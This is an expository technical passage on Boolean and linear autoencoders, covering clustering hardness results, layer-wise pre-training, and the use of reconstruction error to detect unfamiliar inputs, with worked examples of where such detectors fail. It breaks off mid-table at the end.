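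Alternating between the two steps never raises the distortion, but it can stop before reaching the minimum. Suppose the encoder starts by passing on only the last bit. The clusters are then {0000, 0010, 1110} and {0001, 1111, 1101}. Their centroids, the majority strings, are 0010 and 1101, and the total distortion is 6. The strings 1110 and 0001 are equally far from both centroids, and every other string is already in the cluster with the nearer centroid. If the encoder leaves tied strings where they are, the clusters stay the same and the distortion remains 6.

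Swapping two codes in both the encoder and the decoder leaves every output unchanged. This freedom corresponds to the choice of the matrix $C$ in the linear theorem. With three middle units, there are 40,320 equally good ways to assign the eight codes to eight clusters. The codes are arbitrary labels, so two similar clusters can have very different codes.

### The error on a new bit string

If the encoder picks the nearest centroid for every input, the error on a new input is its distance from that centroid. In the example, the training set leaves out ten of the sixteen possible strings. Six of them, such as 0011, have an error of 2, higher than that of any training input. The other four have an error of 1, like most of the training inputs. A detector based on the error would miss 0100, one of these four, even though its first two bits differ and the first two bits were equal in every training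 input.

The result also depends on how well training worked. The alternation stopped early at the centroids 0010 and 1101, which give the new string 0011 an error of 1 and the training input 0001 an error of 2.

Unlike a linear encoder, an unrestricted Boolean encoder can assign a code to each input independently, so the training distortion does not depend on the codes it gives new inputs. Each of the ten unseen strings could get either code, so 1,024 encoders have the same training distortion. With some of them, the autoencoder reconstructs 0100 as 1111, an error of 3. The error can therefore be larger than the distance to the nearest centroid but never smaller, so a low error shows that the input is close to a centroid.

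A centroid may differ from every training input. In the 1985 puzzle, exactly one of eight units is on. With two middle units instead of three, four clusters must cover the eight inputs. The best solution gives three inputs a cluster each and puts the other five together. At most one of those five strings has a 1 in any given position, so their centroid, the majority string, is all zeros. Each of the five has an error of 1, while the all-zeros string, which is not in the training set, has an error of 0. However, at most $2^p$ strings can have an error of 0, whereas a linear autoencoder copies infinitely many inputs perfectly.

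### How hard it is to find the best clusters

Standard linear algebra finds the principal subspace quickly, but no comparably fast method is known for finding the best clusters. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of its input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in a large class called NP. NP includes many problems for which nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP).

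Baldi sketched a proof that clustering bit strings is NP-hard, starting from earlier work that had shown this for points on a flat grid, with distances measured along the grid lines. To turn a grid point into a bit string, each coordinate $t$ is written as $t$ ones followed by zeros, and the two results are put side by side. On a grid with coordinates from 0 to 3, the point $(2,1)$ becomes 110100 and $(0,3)$ becomes 000111. The strings differ in four positions, which matches the grid distance of $2 + 2 = 4$. A majority vote among such strings always gives a string that represents a grid point, because if most strings have a 1 in some position, those same strings have a 1 in every earlier position of that coordinate. An algorithm that clusters bit strings would therefore also cluster grid points.

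His proof applies when the number of clusters grows as a power of the number of examples, for instance with 10 clusters for 100 examples and 100 clusters for 10,000. This needs few middle units, since seven are enough for 128 clusters. For a small number of clusters, however, the paper's abstract states that the problem can be solved in polynomial time. This is correct if every centroid has to be a training input. With 1,000 examples and two clusters, an algorithm can try all 499,500 pairs. The restriction can at most double the distortion, because using a member of a cluster as its centre gives, on average, at most twice the distortion of the best possible string.

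The centroids of a Boolean autoencoder can be any strings, though. Feige (2014) proved in *NP-hardness of hypercube 2-segmentation* that the problem is then NP-hard even for two clusters, which is the case of an autoencoder with a single middle unit. The result had been in the literature since 1998, but apparently without a public proof.

Feige started from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide a graph's vertices into two sets with as many edges as possible running between them. He turned each vertex into $M$ long strings, with a block of $M$ bits for every edge. If the vertex is at one end of the edge, the block is all ones, and if at the other end, all zeros. If the vertex does not touch the edge, the block comes from a set of strings that differ from one another in exactly half their bits, and these largely cancel out in a majority vote. When the two ends of an edge go into different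 clusters, each centroid can match the block of its own vertex exactly. When they go into the same cluster, the ones and zeros tie, and half the bits are wrong whatever the centroid is. If $M$ is large enough, this effect outweighs all others, so the best two clusters give the maximum cut.

Fomin, Golovach and Panolan (2018) report in *Parameterized Low-Rank Binary Matrix Approximation* that the same hardness holds for every fixed number of clusters from two upwards. The claim in Baldi's abstract is therefore false for free centroids unless P = NP. The hard cases arise only when the strings get longer as the number of examples grows and the data fit the clusters poorly. Fomin and colleagues found an exact algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the total distortion but only polynomially with the size of the data, so it finds the clusters reasonably fast when a few of them describe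 the data almost perfectly.

Their paper also covers an autoencoder with an unrestricted encoder and a decoder that must be linear in arithmetic modulo 2, where $1 + 1 = 0$. With one middle unit, the decoder can output only the string of zeros and one other string, and choosing that other string is already NP-hard. The corresponding problem over the real numbers is that of the linear autoencoder, which is easy. The difficulty therefore comes from the restriction to bits and does not require complicated functions.

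An approximate solution is, in principle, much easier to find. *Approximation Schemes for Low-Rank Binary Matrix Approximation Problems* (Fomin, Golovach and colleagues, 2018) gives a randomised algorithm for any fixed number of clusters $k$ and any tolerance $\varepsilon$. The algorithm has a fixed chance of finding a solution with at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times the lowest possible distortion, and its running time is proportional to the size of the data. However, the constant of proportionality has an exponent that grows with $k^4/\varepsilon^2$, which is 25,600 for four clusters and a tolerance of 10 percent, so the algorithm is too slow for training autoencoders in practice.

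### Wide middle layers and autoencoders side by side

An autoencoder whose middle layer is as wide as its input can usually just copy the input, so Baldi considered wide layers interesting only under another constraint, such as noise in the middle layer or a limit on how many units can be active. Noise forces the encoder to store information more than once. If the encoder repeats every bit three times, the decoder can take a majority vote and recover the input even if noise flips one of the three copies.

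Limiting how many units can be on also leads to clustering. If exactly one unit in a layer of 100 binary units must be on, the layer has 100 possible codes, so the network sorts its inputs into at most 100 clusters. If exactly two must be on, there are 4,950 codes. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now use to study language models, also have a wide middle layer with few active units, but those units take real values, so the number of codes is not limited in this way.

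One way to build a wide code, called horizontal composition, is to train two autoencoders separately on the same inputs and join their middle layers into one longer code for the next stage. This helps only if the two have learned different things. Two linear autoencoders with the same number of middle units both learn the principal subspace, so the second adds nothing. With Boolean networks, even an inferior solution can be useful. Suppose one autoencoder has found the best two clusters of the six strings and the other is stuck at a worse solution, with the last bit as its code. Their joint code has two bits and separates the strings into four groups: 0000 with 0010, 0001 alone, 1110 alone, and 1111 with 1101. After a new majority vote in each group, the total distortion is 2, the lowest possible for six different strings and four clusters, compared with 4 for two copies of the better autoencoder.

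### Training a stack one layer at a time

In vertical composition, the codes of one autoencoder are the training inputs of the next. Linear layers can reach the global optimum when trained one at a time, because their principal subspaces are nested. Baldi claimed the same for unrestricted Boolean layers, but only sketched a proof in his paper.

The claim is true only if merging clusters from the best large set can always produce the best small set. A counterexample, which does not come from Baldi's paper, shows that this can be impossible. It uses the code from the hardness proof on a single line, so that position $t$ becomes an 11-bit string of $t$ ones followed by zeros. The Hamming distance between two strings is then the distance between their positions. The training set has ten strings: four at position 0, one at 4, one at 5, two at 9 and two at 11.

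The first autoencoder has two middle units, so it can form only four clusters and has to merge at least two of the five positions. Merging positions 4 and 5 gives a distortion of 1. Merging any other pair of neighbours gives 4, and merging positions further apart gives more. The best four clusters therefore keep 4 and 5 together.

The second autoencoder has one middle unit and must reduce the four clusters to two. The best two clusters for the original data put 0 with 4, and 5 with 9 and 11. With centroids at 0 and 9, the distances add up to 4 in the first cluster and $4 + 0 + 4 = 8$ in the second, for a total of 12. But this solution separates 4 from 5, which the second autoencoder can no longer do, because both have the same code. Four clusters can be merged into two in seven ways:

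| One cluster | The other cluster | Total distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5, 9, 11 | 13 |
| 0, 4, 5 | 9, 11 | 13 |
| 0, 4, 5, 9 | 11 | 27 |
| 0, 9 | 4, 5, 11 | 31 |
| 0, 11 | 4, 5, 9 | 31 |
| 0, 4, 5, 11 | 9 | 31 |
| 0, 9, 11 | 4, 5 | 41 |

The claim is false for these data, because training one layer at a time gives a distortion of at least 13, while a network with the same layers can reach 12.

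The table measures distortion in the original 11 bits, which favours the stack. If the second autoencoder receives only the two-bit codes and measures distortion between them, the result can be much worse, because the codes are arbitrary labels. Suppose the first encoder has assigned 00 to position 0, 10 to position 9, 01 to positions 4 and 5, and 11 to position 11. Merging 00 with 10 and 01 with 11 then gives the lowest possible distortion between codes, 4, but a distortion of 31 in the original bits.

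If the second stage instead measures distances between the first stage's centroids, the triangle inequality ensures that the final distortion exceeds the optimum by at most twice the first stage's distortion, so the total here is at most 14. Adjusting the stages jointly afterwards may remove the remaining excess. For example, one of the two solutions with a distortion of 13 has centroids at 0 and 9. If the encoder of the whole stack then assigns every input to the nearer centroid, position 4 moves to 0 and the distortion falls to 12.

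### Layer-by-layer pre-training and its decline

Stacking was a practical question in 2012 because back-propagation often gave poor results on networks with many layers when it started from random weights. From 2006, many researchers therefore first trained the layers one at a time on unlabelled data, which they called pre-training. They then ran back-propagation through the whole network to adjust all the weights together.

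The usual building block for the first phase was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a network with one layer of pixels and one layer of binary features. An image switches on each feature with a probability that depends on the feature's weighted input. The active features then produce a reconstruction of the image, and the features respond once more, this time to the reconstruction. The weight between pixel $v_i$ and feature $h_j$ changes by

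$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\big),$$

where each bracket is the fraction of cases in which both are on, first for real images and then for reconstructions. When this layer has finished learning, its features become the input of the next one. One such stack reduced 784-pixel images of handwritten digits to two numbers, by way of layers with 1,000, 500 and 250 units.

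Baldi concluded that restricted Boltzmann machines had no special role in deep networks. In his view, the basic operation in a deep network was clustering, which other kinds of autoencoder could perform just as well. Even the linear autoencoder clusters its inputs, since it gives the same code to all inputs with the same projection. For example, the two-thermometer network outputs $(1,1)$ for $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(1,1)$.

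Later practice supported Baldi's view of restricted Boltzmann machines, which are now rare in deep networks. *Deep Learning in Science* (Baldi, 2020) gives autoencoders their own chapter and covers restricted Boltzmann machines in a subsection on recurrent networks. But training one layer at a time also went out of use, because more data, faster computers, better starting weights and rectified linear units allowed back-propagation to train all the layers of a deep network from the start.

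Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel*, helped explain why layer-by-layer learning has limits. They studied local learning rules, in which the change to a weight depends only on quantities available at that connection, such as the activities of the two units it joins. They concluded that a stack of layers trained this way can learn interesting representations but "cannot learn complex input-output functions", even if the top layer has targets. To learn such functions, the lower layers must receive information about the targets, which requires a channel running backwards from the output.

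The six bit strings illustrate this difficulty. Suppose the task is to report each string's last bit. The best autoencoder with one middle unit puts 0000, 0001 and 0010 into one cluster, though their last bits are 0, 1 and 0. A later layer that receives only the cluster's code can get at most four of the six strings right. The encoder that passes on the last bit gets all six right, even though it got stuck at a distortion of 6 instead of 4. Nothing in the first layer's training favors this encoder if the targets aren't used.

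Baldi and Sadowski also compared algorithms that send information backwards. For each algorithm, they divided the number of bits it delivers per weight about the slope of the error by the number of operations it needs per weight. Back-propagation scored highest. The finding favours training the whole network together and weakens the idea that clustering one layer at a time is the basic operation of deep learning. A layer may still group its inputs, but the task should influence how it groups them.

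Learning from unlabelled data continued after the layer-by-layer method fell out of use. In self-supervised learning, the data supply the targets, as they do for an autoencoder. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and other networks learn to fill in missing parts of an image. Developers still call this phase pre-training, but back-propagation now adjusts all the layers at once.

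### How much depth is useful

Baldi also concluded that the useful depth of a network may be constant, meaning that it need not grow with the size of the problem. This is easy to accept for unrestricted Boolean functions, because one layer can compute any encoder and another any decoder. Real units are more limited. For example, a threshold unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches some threshold, and 0 otherwise. It cannot compute the exclusive or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each bit alone would have to reach the threshold, so the two together would reach it too.

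This limitation can make a network with a single hidden layer too shallow. For example, a network with two hidden units cannot perfectly copy the four strings 000, 011, 101 and 110. It would have to give each string its own two-bit code. The three output positions divide the strings into pairs in all three possible ways, so however the codes are assigned, one position has the same value for the strings coded 00 and 11 and the opposite value for those coded 01 and 10. The output unit for that position would have to compute XOR or its negation, which a single threshold unit cannot do.

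In *On the Compressive Power of Boolean Threshold Autoencoders*, Melkman, Guo and colleagues (2020) proved that for any set of $T$ different bit strings, there is a threshold-unit autoencoder with seven layers, counting input and output, that copies every string perfectly using the smallest possible middle layer. That layer has $\log_2 T$ units, rounded up, or 10 units for 1,024 strings. Five layers suffice if the layers on either side of the middle may have one unit per string.

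Most of the difficulty is in the decoder. Melkman and colleagues showed that a three-layer encoder can give every string its own code if the middle layer is twice the minimum size. The decoder needs more layers or many more units to turn these compact codes back into the original strings.

These theorems support constant depth only for copying a training set, and they prove that suitable weights exist without showing that training would find them. In practice, developers have found networks deeper than seven layers useful. Since the mid-2010s they have built image classifiers with more than a hundred layers, and large language models can be as deep. An autoencoder that copies every training string perfectly would be of little use as a detector without a further condition on its encoder. The theorems do not specify which code a new string gets, so its reconstruction error could be its distance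 to any training string, not just the nearest.

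## The argument for using reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar inputs

In both cases that Baldi solved, a low reconstruction error means exactly that the input is close to the principal subspace or to the centre of a cluster. Most working detectors use nonlinear networks with several layers, for which nobody has an equally exact interpretation. Their developers rely on an argument based partly on the theory and partly on experience with data.

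### From familiar inputs to an alarm

Developers first collect inputs that they accept as familiar, usually the task network's own training data, and set some of them aside. They train the autoencoder on the rest and compute its reconstruction error for each held-out input. They set the threshold at a high percentile of these errors, often the 99th. In operation, the monitor reports a new input as unfamiliar if its reconstruction error exceeds the threshold. Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) recount in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* that early detectors based the threshold on the largest error in the training set. A single odd training input could push such a threshold far too high, which is a good reason to use a percentile.

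The held-out errors determine how many false alarms to expect. Suppose there are 999 of them and the threshold is the tenth highest. If a new familiar input comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 1 percent chance of landing in the top ten and raising an alarm. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would still raise about 18 false alarms a minute. Some uses need a lower rate. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect simulated maps of the universe's matter that rest on different physical assumptions from the training maps, with entries scored at false-alarm rates between 5 and 0.1 percent.

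The calculation holds however bad the autoencoder is. A network with random weights would also raise an alarm for 1 percent of familiar inputs, and it might miss nearly everything unfamiliar. The held-out data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they can't show how many the monitor will miss. Confidence that it will catch them, and that catching them is useful, rests on five premises:

1. Familiar inputs lie near a set much smaller than the whole input space.
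2. Training makes the autoencoder reproduce inputs near that set, including ones that were not in the training data.
3. The autoencoder reproduces other inputs badly.
4. The size of the error ranks inputs by how unfamiliar they are.
5. The task network is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The linear theory supports part of this argument. A trained linear autoencoder reproduces inputs near the principal subspace well, even if it has never seen them, and reproduces inputs far from it badly. But the subspace extends well beyond the data and includes inputs as unfamiliar as the thermometer readings $(300,300)$. Premise 3 therefore holds only for inputs outside the subspace, and the error ranks inputs by their distance from it, which may not match how unfamiliar they are. Premise 1 is about the data, and we can test it using the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Premise 5 is about a different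 network, so only tests on deployed systems can support it.

For nonlinear autoencoders, all five premises are empirical. Premise 3 is the most doubtful because these networks sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well, but the others also have weaknesses.

### Early experiments, 1995 to 2014

Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*, trained an autoencoder only on positive examples of a class. They expected it to reconstruct new positive examples accurately and negative ones badly, which would let them classify an example by its reconstruction error. They compared their system, Hippo, with C4.5, a program that learns decision trees from labelled examples.

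In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues (1995) trained an autoencoder on frequency spectra from a healthy electric motor. In laboratory tests, its reconstruction error was small for healthy motors and larger for a motor with a fault. The researchers then built a monitoring system around it. The approach suits machines that run normally almost all the time, because training requires no recordings of faults.

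In 2002, Hawkins, He and colleagues tried the idea on much larger data in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*. They used a public collection of nearly five million network connections, of which 80 percent were attacks. An autoencoder trained on all of them would have learned attacks as the normal case, so they kept only the 703,066 connections with a successful login, of which 0.5 percent were attacks. They trained a separate autoencoder for each type of service, using each connection's duration and the number of bytes sent in each direction.

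Their middle layer had three units, as many as the input, but each unit could take only about four values. This left 64 possible codes, too few to copy every input exactly. In Baldi's framework, this is a network with real inputs and discrete codes, and ideal training would sort the connections into at most 64 clusters. The best result was for web traffic, where the 1 percent of connections with the highest errors included all 2,211 intrusions, though about three in five connections in that group were harmless.

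Hawkins and his colleagues also tested a medical dataset with nine measurements per record. They kept 39 records of malignant tumours and 444 of benign ones. Of the 40 records with the highest errors, 30 were malignant, compared with about three expected in a random selection of 40. All 39 malignant records were among the 112 with the highest errors.

Sakurada and Yairi (2014), in *Dimensionality Reduction with the Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection of Spacecrafts*, trained an autoencoder on data from a Japanese test satellite. The data had 965 time steps, each with 17 measurements of temperature, voltage and current. They trained on the first 600 steps and tested on the other 365, which contained a real fault. The reconstruction error rose clearly near step 930, and they attributed the rise to the fault. This shows that the method can work, but a detection rate can't be estimated from one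 fault.

The networks in these early experiments were tiny by current standards, but the method has hardly changed. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, list reconstruction as one of four families of OOD detectors. The others use a classifier's raw outputs, its internal features, or models that generate data. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes an autoencoder among its eight reference detectors and gives much the same justification as Japkowicz and her colleagues did, but warns that the network "can reconstruct some OOD inputs too well". Reconstruction error is also one of the baselines for entrants to beat in the contest that Dai and colleagues describe.

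### Few effective dimensions

Familiar inputs should fill only a small part of the input space. If a camera moves through a room where nothing else changes, each picture depends only on the camera's position and orientation, which take three numbers each to describe. The pictures therefore lie on a surface of at most six dimensions, however many pixels the camera has. People and changing light add more dimensions, but usually far fewer than there are pixels. Sakurada and Yairi make the same argument for spacecraft, whose measurements can number in the thousands but are strongly correlated.

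The experimental evidence is mostly indirect and comes from autoencoders with very narrow middle layers, which reproduce familiar inputs reasonably well. In *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*, Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022) trained autoencoders on pictures from robots in tunnels, a factory and corridors. Sixteen middle units were enough for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. In the web traffic that Hawkins and colleagues studied, only ten of the 64 codes occurred, and one of them covered 95 percent of the connections. These results support premise 1 only approximately, because the copies are imperfect, and a blurred copy may omit texture that would take many more dimensions to describe.

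The small set can also be strongly curved, in which case a linear autoencoder may need many middle units to represent it. Suppose a single bright dot can appear at any of 100 positions in a row of pixels. One number, the dot's position, identifies each picture, but the covariance matrix of the 100 pictures has 99 equal eigenvalues, so a linear autoencoder with 16 middle units would retain only about 16 percent of the variance. A nonlinear autoencoder could in principle encode the position in a single unit.

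Premise 1 is true of many kinds of data, but it is too weak to support detection on its own. Pictures of an empty corridor have few effective dimensions, and so do pictures of the same corridor with a person in it. Detection also requires the autoencoder's sheet to pass close to the pictures of the empty corridor and stay away from those with a person.

### How wide the middle layer should be

Whether it does depends a good deal on the number of middle units. Suppose the inputs vary independently in three directions, with standard deviations of 10, 5 and 0.1, and a fault shifts an input by 3 along the last of these. That is 30 standard deviations, so the fault is extreme. A linear autoencoder treats it as follows:

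| Middle units | Average error of familiar inputs | Average error added by the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.01 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

With one unit, the network can't reproduce ordinary variation in the second direction. A threshold high enough to allow that variation misses the fault, while a lower one makes the monitor reject many familiar inputs. With two units, the fault's error is about 900 times the average. With three units, the network copies everything, including the fault.

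Mantegazza and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks. Widening the middle layer lowered the error on both normal and anomalous pictures, and the two were easiest to tell apart at an intermediate width of 16 units on all three datasets. Networks with too few filters in the first layer reproduced even normal pictures poorly and were worse at detecting anomalies.

Rausch and colleagues trained autoencoders on seven of the ten handwritten digits and tested them on the other three. A network with 50 middle units missed 83 of 100 unfamiliar digits. Reducing the middle layer to seven units cut the misses to 57, and making the layers around it larger and more numerous cut them to 8. Their rule is to use between $\log_2 n$ and $n$ middle units for $n$ classes, here three to seven. A real-valued unit can carry much more than one bit, so the lower limit would make more sense for Boolean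 units, where three bits give eight codes. The rule is therefore better understood as a heuristic that worked on this dataset.

An autoencoder can fail to copy unfamiliar inputs even when its hidden layer is as wide as its input. When Sakurada and Yairi kept all 17 dimensions in PCA, it copied every input with only rounding errors of around $10^{-14}$, so the error no longer revealed the fault. An autoencoder with 17 hidden units still revealed it, and more clearly than one with six, because its error on normal data was lower. This is probably because its hidden units were sigmoids and its training penalised large weights, including the large decoder weights that a sigmoid network needs to approximate a linear one.

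All these comparisons used unfamiliar inputs, which a developer may not have in practice. Mantegazza and colleagues chose the width that best separated normal from anomalous pictures, and Rausch and colleagues chose their final design by trying several on the detection task, so their best figures are probably optimistic. A developer who has only familiar inputs sees the error fall as the middle layer widens, and can't tell from it when to stop. In the linear case, a sudden drop in the eigenvalues, such as the one from 25 to 0.01 above, would suggest where to stop, but real data may not have such a drop.

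### Familiar inputs outside the training set

A low training error does not establish premise 2. A linear autoencoder with 50 middle units can copy any 50 training images perfectly, because 50 images span at most 50 dimensions. New images of the same kind could still have large errors, and the monitor would then report them as unfamiliar.

Sakurada and Yairi saw this happen with kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a nonlinear transformation of the inputs. With 30 dimensions, it reproduced the 600 training steps closely, but its errors jumped as soon as the test steps began, long before the fault. Their autoencoder did not do this, which they attributed to the penalty on large weights.

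A milder version of this problem probably affected the best network of Rausch and colleagues. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images, so about one in 100 new images of the seven familiar digits should have exceeded it. For the network with 50 middle units, none did. For the larger network that missed only 8 unfamiliar digits, 8 familiar ones exceeded it, far more than chance would explain. That network must have reproduced its training images better than new images of the same digits. A threshold set on held-out images would have been higher, so it would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more unfamiliar digits.

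### Anomalies in the training data

The procedure assumes that the collected inputs are familiar. Large datasets often contain unnoticed anomalies, and an autoencoder can learn to copy those too.

In the linear case it is possible to calculate how many it takes. The two thermometers had a variance of 9 in the direction where they rise and fall together and 1 in the direction where they differ. Suppose 5 percent of the training inputs now come from a fault that drives them apart, half at $(10,-10)$ and half at $(-10,10)$. The variance in the common direction falls to 8.55, while in the other direction it rises to

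$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 200 = 10.95 .$$

With one middle unit, the autoencoder now keeps the wrong direction and copies the fault perfectly. If 1 percent of the training inputs are faulty, the network does not change and the fault has an error of 200. The network switches to the wrong direction when the faulty share reaches just below 4 percent. For a fault three times as large, it switches below half a percent, because squaring the errors gives extreme inputs a large influence on training.

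Hawkins and colleagues left the intrusions in their training data. The sample of web traffic contained 22 intrusions among 5,674 connections, or 0.4 percent, and the network still ranked all the intrusions in the top 1 percent. However, including them did affect the codes the network learned. Intrusions made up 2,202 of the 2,233 connections with one of the ten codes. A decoder with a separate code for intrusions could learn to reproduce them well if they were more common, or perhaps with longer training. The training set for file transfers contained 7.7 percent intrusions, but the two services differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of more intrusions.

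Anomalies among the held-out inputs cause a different problem by raising the threshold. If 20 of 1,000 held-out inputs are anomalies and have the 20 highest errors, a threshold at the 99th percentile falls in the middle of them. The monitor then accepts about half of similar anomalies, even if the autoencoder reproduces them all badly.

### What the error measures

Premise 4 depends on how one measures the difference between input and output. With sensor data, even the choice of units matters, because recording a voltage in millivolts instead of volts multiplies its squared error by a million, and the other sensors then hardly affect the total. Sakurada and Yairi avoided this by rescaling each measured variable to a mean of zero and a variance of one.

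Even after rescaling, the error is not a good measure of rarity. Suppose a linear autoencoder discards two directions, in which familiar inputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that deviates by 2 in the first direction is fairly ordinary and has a squared error of 4. An input that deviates by 1 in the second is ten standard deviations from the mean, but its squared error is only 1. The Mahalanobis distance, another of the detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench*, divides each squared deviation by the variance in its direction. The two inputs then score 4 and 100, so the rarer one scores higher. *OOD-RL-Bench* also warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability. An input with twice the error is not necessarily twice as likely to be unfamiliar.

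The usual score for images is the sum of the squared differences of all the pixels, which gives plain images low scores and small objects little weight. Take a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, 4,096 in all, with brightness between 0 and 1. Suppose the autoencoder reproduces the overall shape of a familiar rough wall but not its fine texture, and is off by 0.1 at each pixel. A second picture shows the same wall with a screw covering 5 by 5 pixels. The network omits the screw, so it is off by 0.5 at those 25 pixels. A third picture shows only mist, which is nearly uniform, so the network is off by only 0.02 at each pixel.

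| Picture | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar wall | $4096 \times 0.1^2$ | 41.0 |
| The wall with a screw | $4071 \times 0.1^2 + 25 \times 0.5^2$ | 47.0 |
| Mist | $4096 \times 0.02^2$ | 1.6 |

Judged by reconstruction error, the mist looks more familiar than the wall, even though the wall is the familiar input. The screw raises the error by 15 percent, which is less than a slightly rougher wall would. If the network is off by 0.11 at each pixel of a rougher wall with no screw, the error is 49.6. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones makes the screw even harder to detect, because it then raises the total by only about 2 percent.

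Mantegazza and colleagues ran into both problems. Their robots' cameras produced 512 by 512 pixel frames. One detector shrank the whole frame to 64 by 64 pixels, and another cut 64 by 64 pixel patches from the full-sized frame and averaged their scores. Both used absolute differences. For mist, the AUROC was 0.95 with the shrunken frame but 0.10 with the patches, so in nine out of ten comparisons a normal frame scored as more unfamiliar than a misty one. A patch of mist is easy to copy because it has little contrast, whereas the whole frame shows the mist's large-scale structure, which the network had not learned.

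With the shrunken frame, the AUROC for detecting screws on the floor, which can puncture a robot's tyres, was 0.48, no better than guessing. Full-resolution patches raised this only to 0.55. For a tape stretched across the drone's path, the patches did worse than the shrunken frame, with an AUROC of 0.25 against 0.48. The shrunken frame reached 1.00 for a tilted camera or a dirty lens, both of which affect much of the picture. The average AUROC over the three datasets was 0.82, which doesn't show how much detection depends on the size of the hazard.

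The score can also be based on the task network's output. Rausch and colleagues gave a digit classifier both the original image and the autoencoder's copy, and flagged the image as unfamiliar if the two results differed. In a test, this method flagged all 100 unfamiliar digits and all 100 letters. It also wrongly flagged 20 of 100 familiar digits, compared with 8 for squared error with the same autoencoder.

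## Why some unfamiliar inputs are reconstructed well

A linear autoencoder exactly reproduces any input in the principal subspace, however far it lies from the training data, so premise 3, that an autoencoder reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly, fails there. In the example with two thermometers, the ordinary input $(1,-1)$ has a squared error of 2, while $(100,100)$ has an error of 0. A fire could heat both thermometers to readings like $(100,100)$, but a monitor based on reconstruction error would not raise an alarm.

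A Boolean autoencoder with $p$ middle units reproduces at most $2^p$ inputs exactly, so it cannot fail on this scale. Practical autoencoders fall between the Boolean and linear cases. They have real-valued codes, like the linear autoencoder, but their nonlinear units can limit how far the set of possible outputs extends.

### Exact copies far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that a linear autoencoder has zero error on inputs arbitrarily far from everything in its training set. Their proof projects the training inputs onto the principal subspace, picks a projected point at the outer edge of the resulting set, and moves outwards from it within the subspace to a new point $a$. For every training input $x_i$ with projection $Px_i$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

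$$\lVert x_i - a\rVert^2 = \lVert x_i - Px_i\rVert^2 + \lVert Px_i - a\rVert^2 .$$

The last term grows without limit as $a$ moves outward, so $a can be arbitrarily far from all the training inputs. Its error stays at zero because it remains in the subspace. With the thermometers, the projected training inputs are $(3,3)$, $(-3,-3)$ and $(0,0)$, which occurs twice. The point $(100,100)$ is farther out in the same direction as $(3,3)$, about 137 away from the nearest training input.

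The proof assumes that every training input was normal, so cleaning the training data does not prevent the failure. Letting the network learn a shift doesn't prevent it either, because the subspace then passes through the mean of the data but still extends without limit.

The same thing can happen with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are off when their weighted sum is negative. Bouman and Heskes considered normal data that lie exactly on a diagonal line. Suppose the two thermometers always agree and their readings stay between $(-3,-3)$ and $(3,3)$. An autoencoder with one rectified middle unit can copy these readings perfectly by computing

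$$h = \max\!\left(0,\ \tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2} + 3\right), \qquad \text{output} = (h-3,\ h-3).$$

For a fire that gives the input $(100,100)$, the unit's value is 103 and the output is $(100,100)$, so the error is zero and this monitor would miss the fire. For a severe frost that gives $(-100,-100)$, the unit is off and the output is $(-3,-3)$, so the error is 18,818 and the monitor would report the frost.

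In a larger network of ReLUs, different units are on in different parts of the input space. There are only finitely many combinations of active units, so along any straight line away from the data the combination eventually stops changing. Beyond that point the network is linear apart from a constant. Whether it also copies its input there depends on how well the encoder and decoder match. Suppose that far out along the diagonal the output is 0.99 times the input. Then $(100,100)$ becomes $(99,99)$, with an error of 2, no more than the linear network's error on the ordinary input $(1,-1)$. At $(1000,1000)$ the error is 200. The region of low error can therefore extend far beyond the data before it ends.

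Bouman and Heskes found regions of low error outside the training data in small networks with two inputs and one middle unit. They trained one network of ReLUs on 100 points from a single bell-shaped cloud. Its mean squared error was below 0.1 in an area well outside the cloud, and lower there than over much of the cloud. For points scattered around the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$, the areas of low error outside the data were larger, even when the network had layers of 100 and 20 units on each side of the middle unit.

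Sigmoid units did better on the single cloud. Their output levels off for large inputs, and the region of low error ended roughly where the data did. But sigmoids are hard to train in deep networks. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so an error signal passing back through ten sigmoid layers can shrink by a factor of a million. Developers therefore mostly use ReLUs, often with sigmoids in the last layer to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. All camera images already fall within that range, so the network can still output many unfamiliar images.

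### False matches between clusters

Sigmoids do not prevent another failure that occurs when the normal data form separate groups. Bouman and Heskes trained the same small networks on two clouds of points. An area between the clouds had low error with ReLUs, and a line across the gap had low error with sigmoids. No point on that line had a lower error than every normal point, but a substantial part of the line had a lower error than many of them.

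Suppose the two thermometer readings are always close to either $(-3,-3)$ or $(3,3)$, as in a room that is either heated or not. A network with one middle unit that uses $\tanh$, a sigmoid rescaled to run from $-1$ to 1, could average the readings to $m$ and output $3\tanh(m/1.5)/\tanh(2)$ for both.

| Input | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $(3,3)$, normal | $(3,3)$ | 0 |
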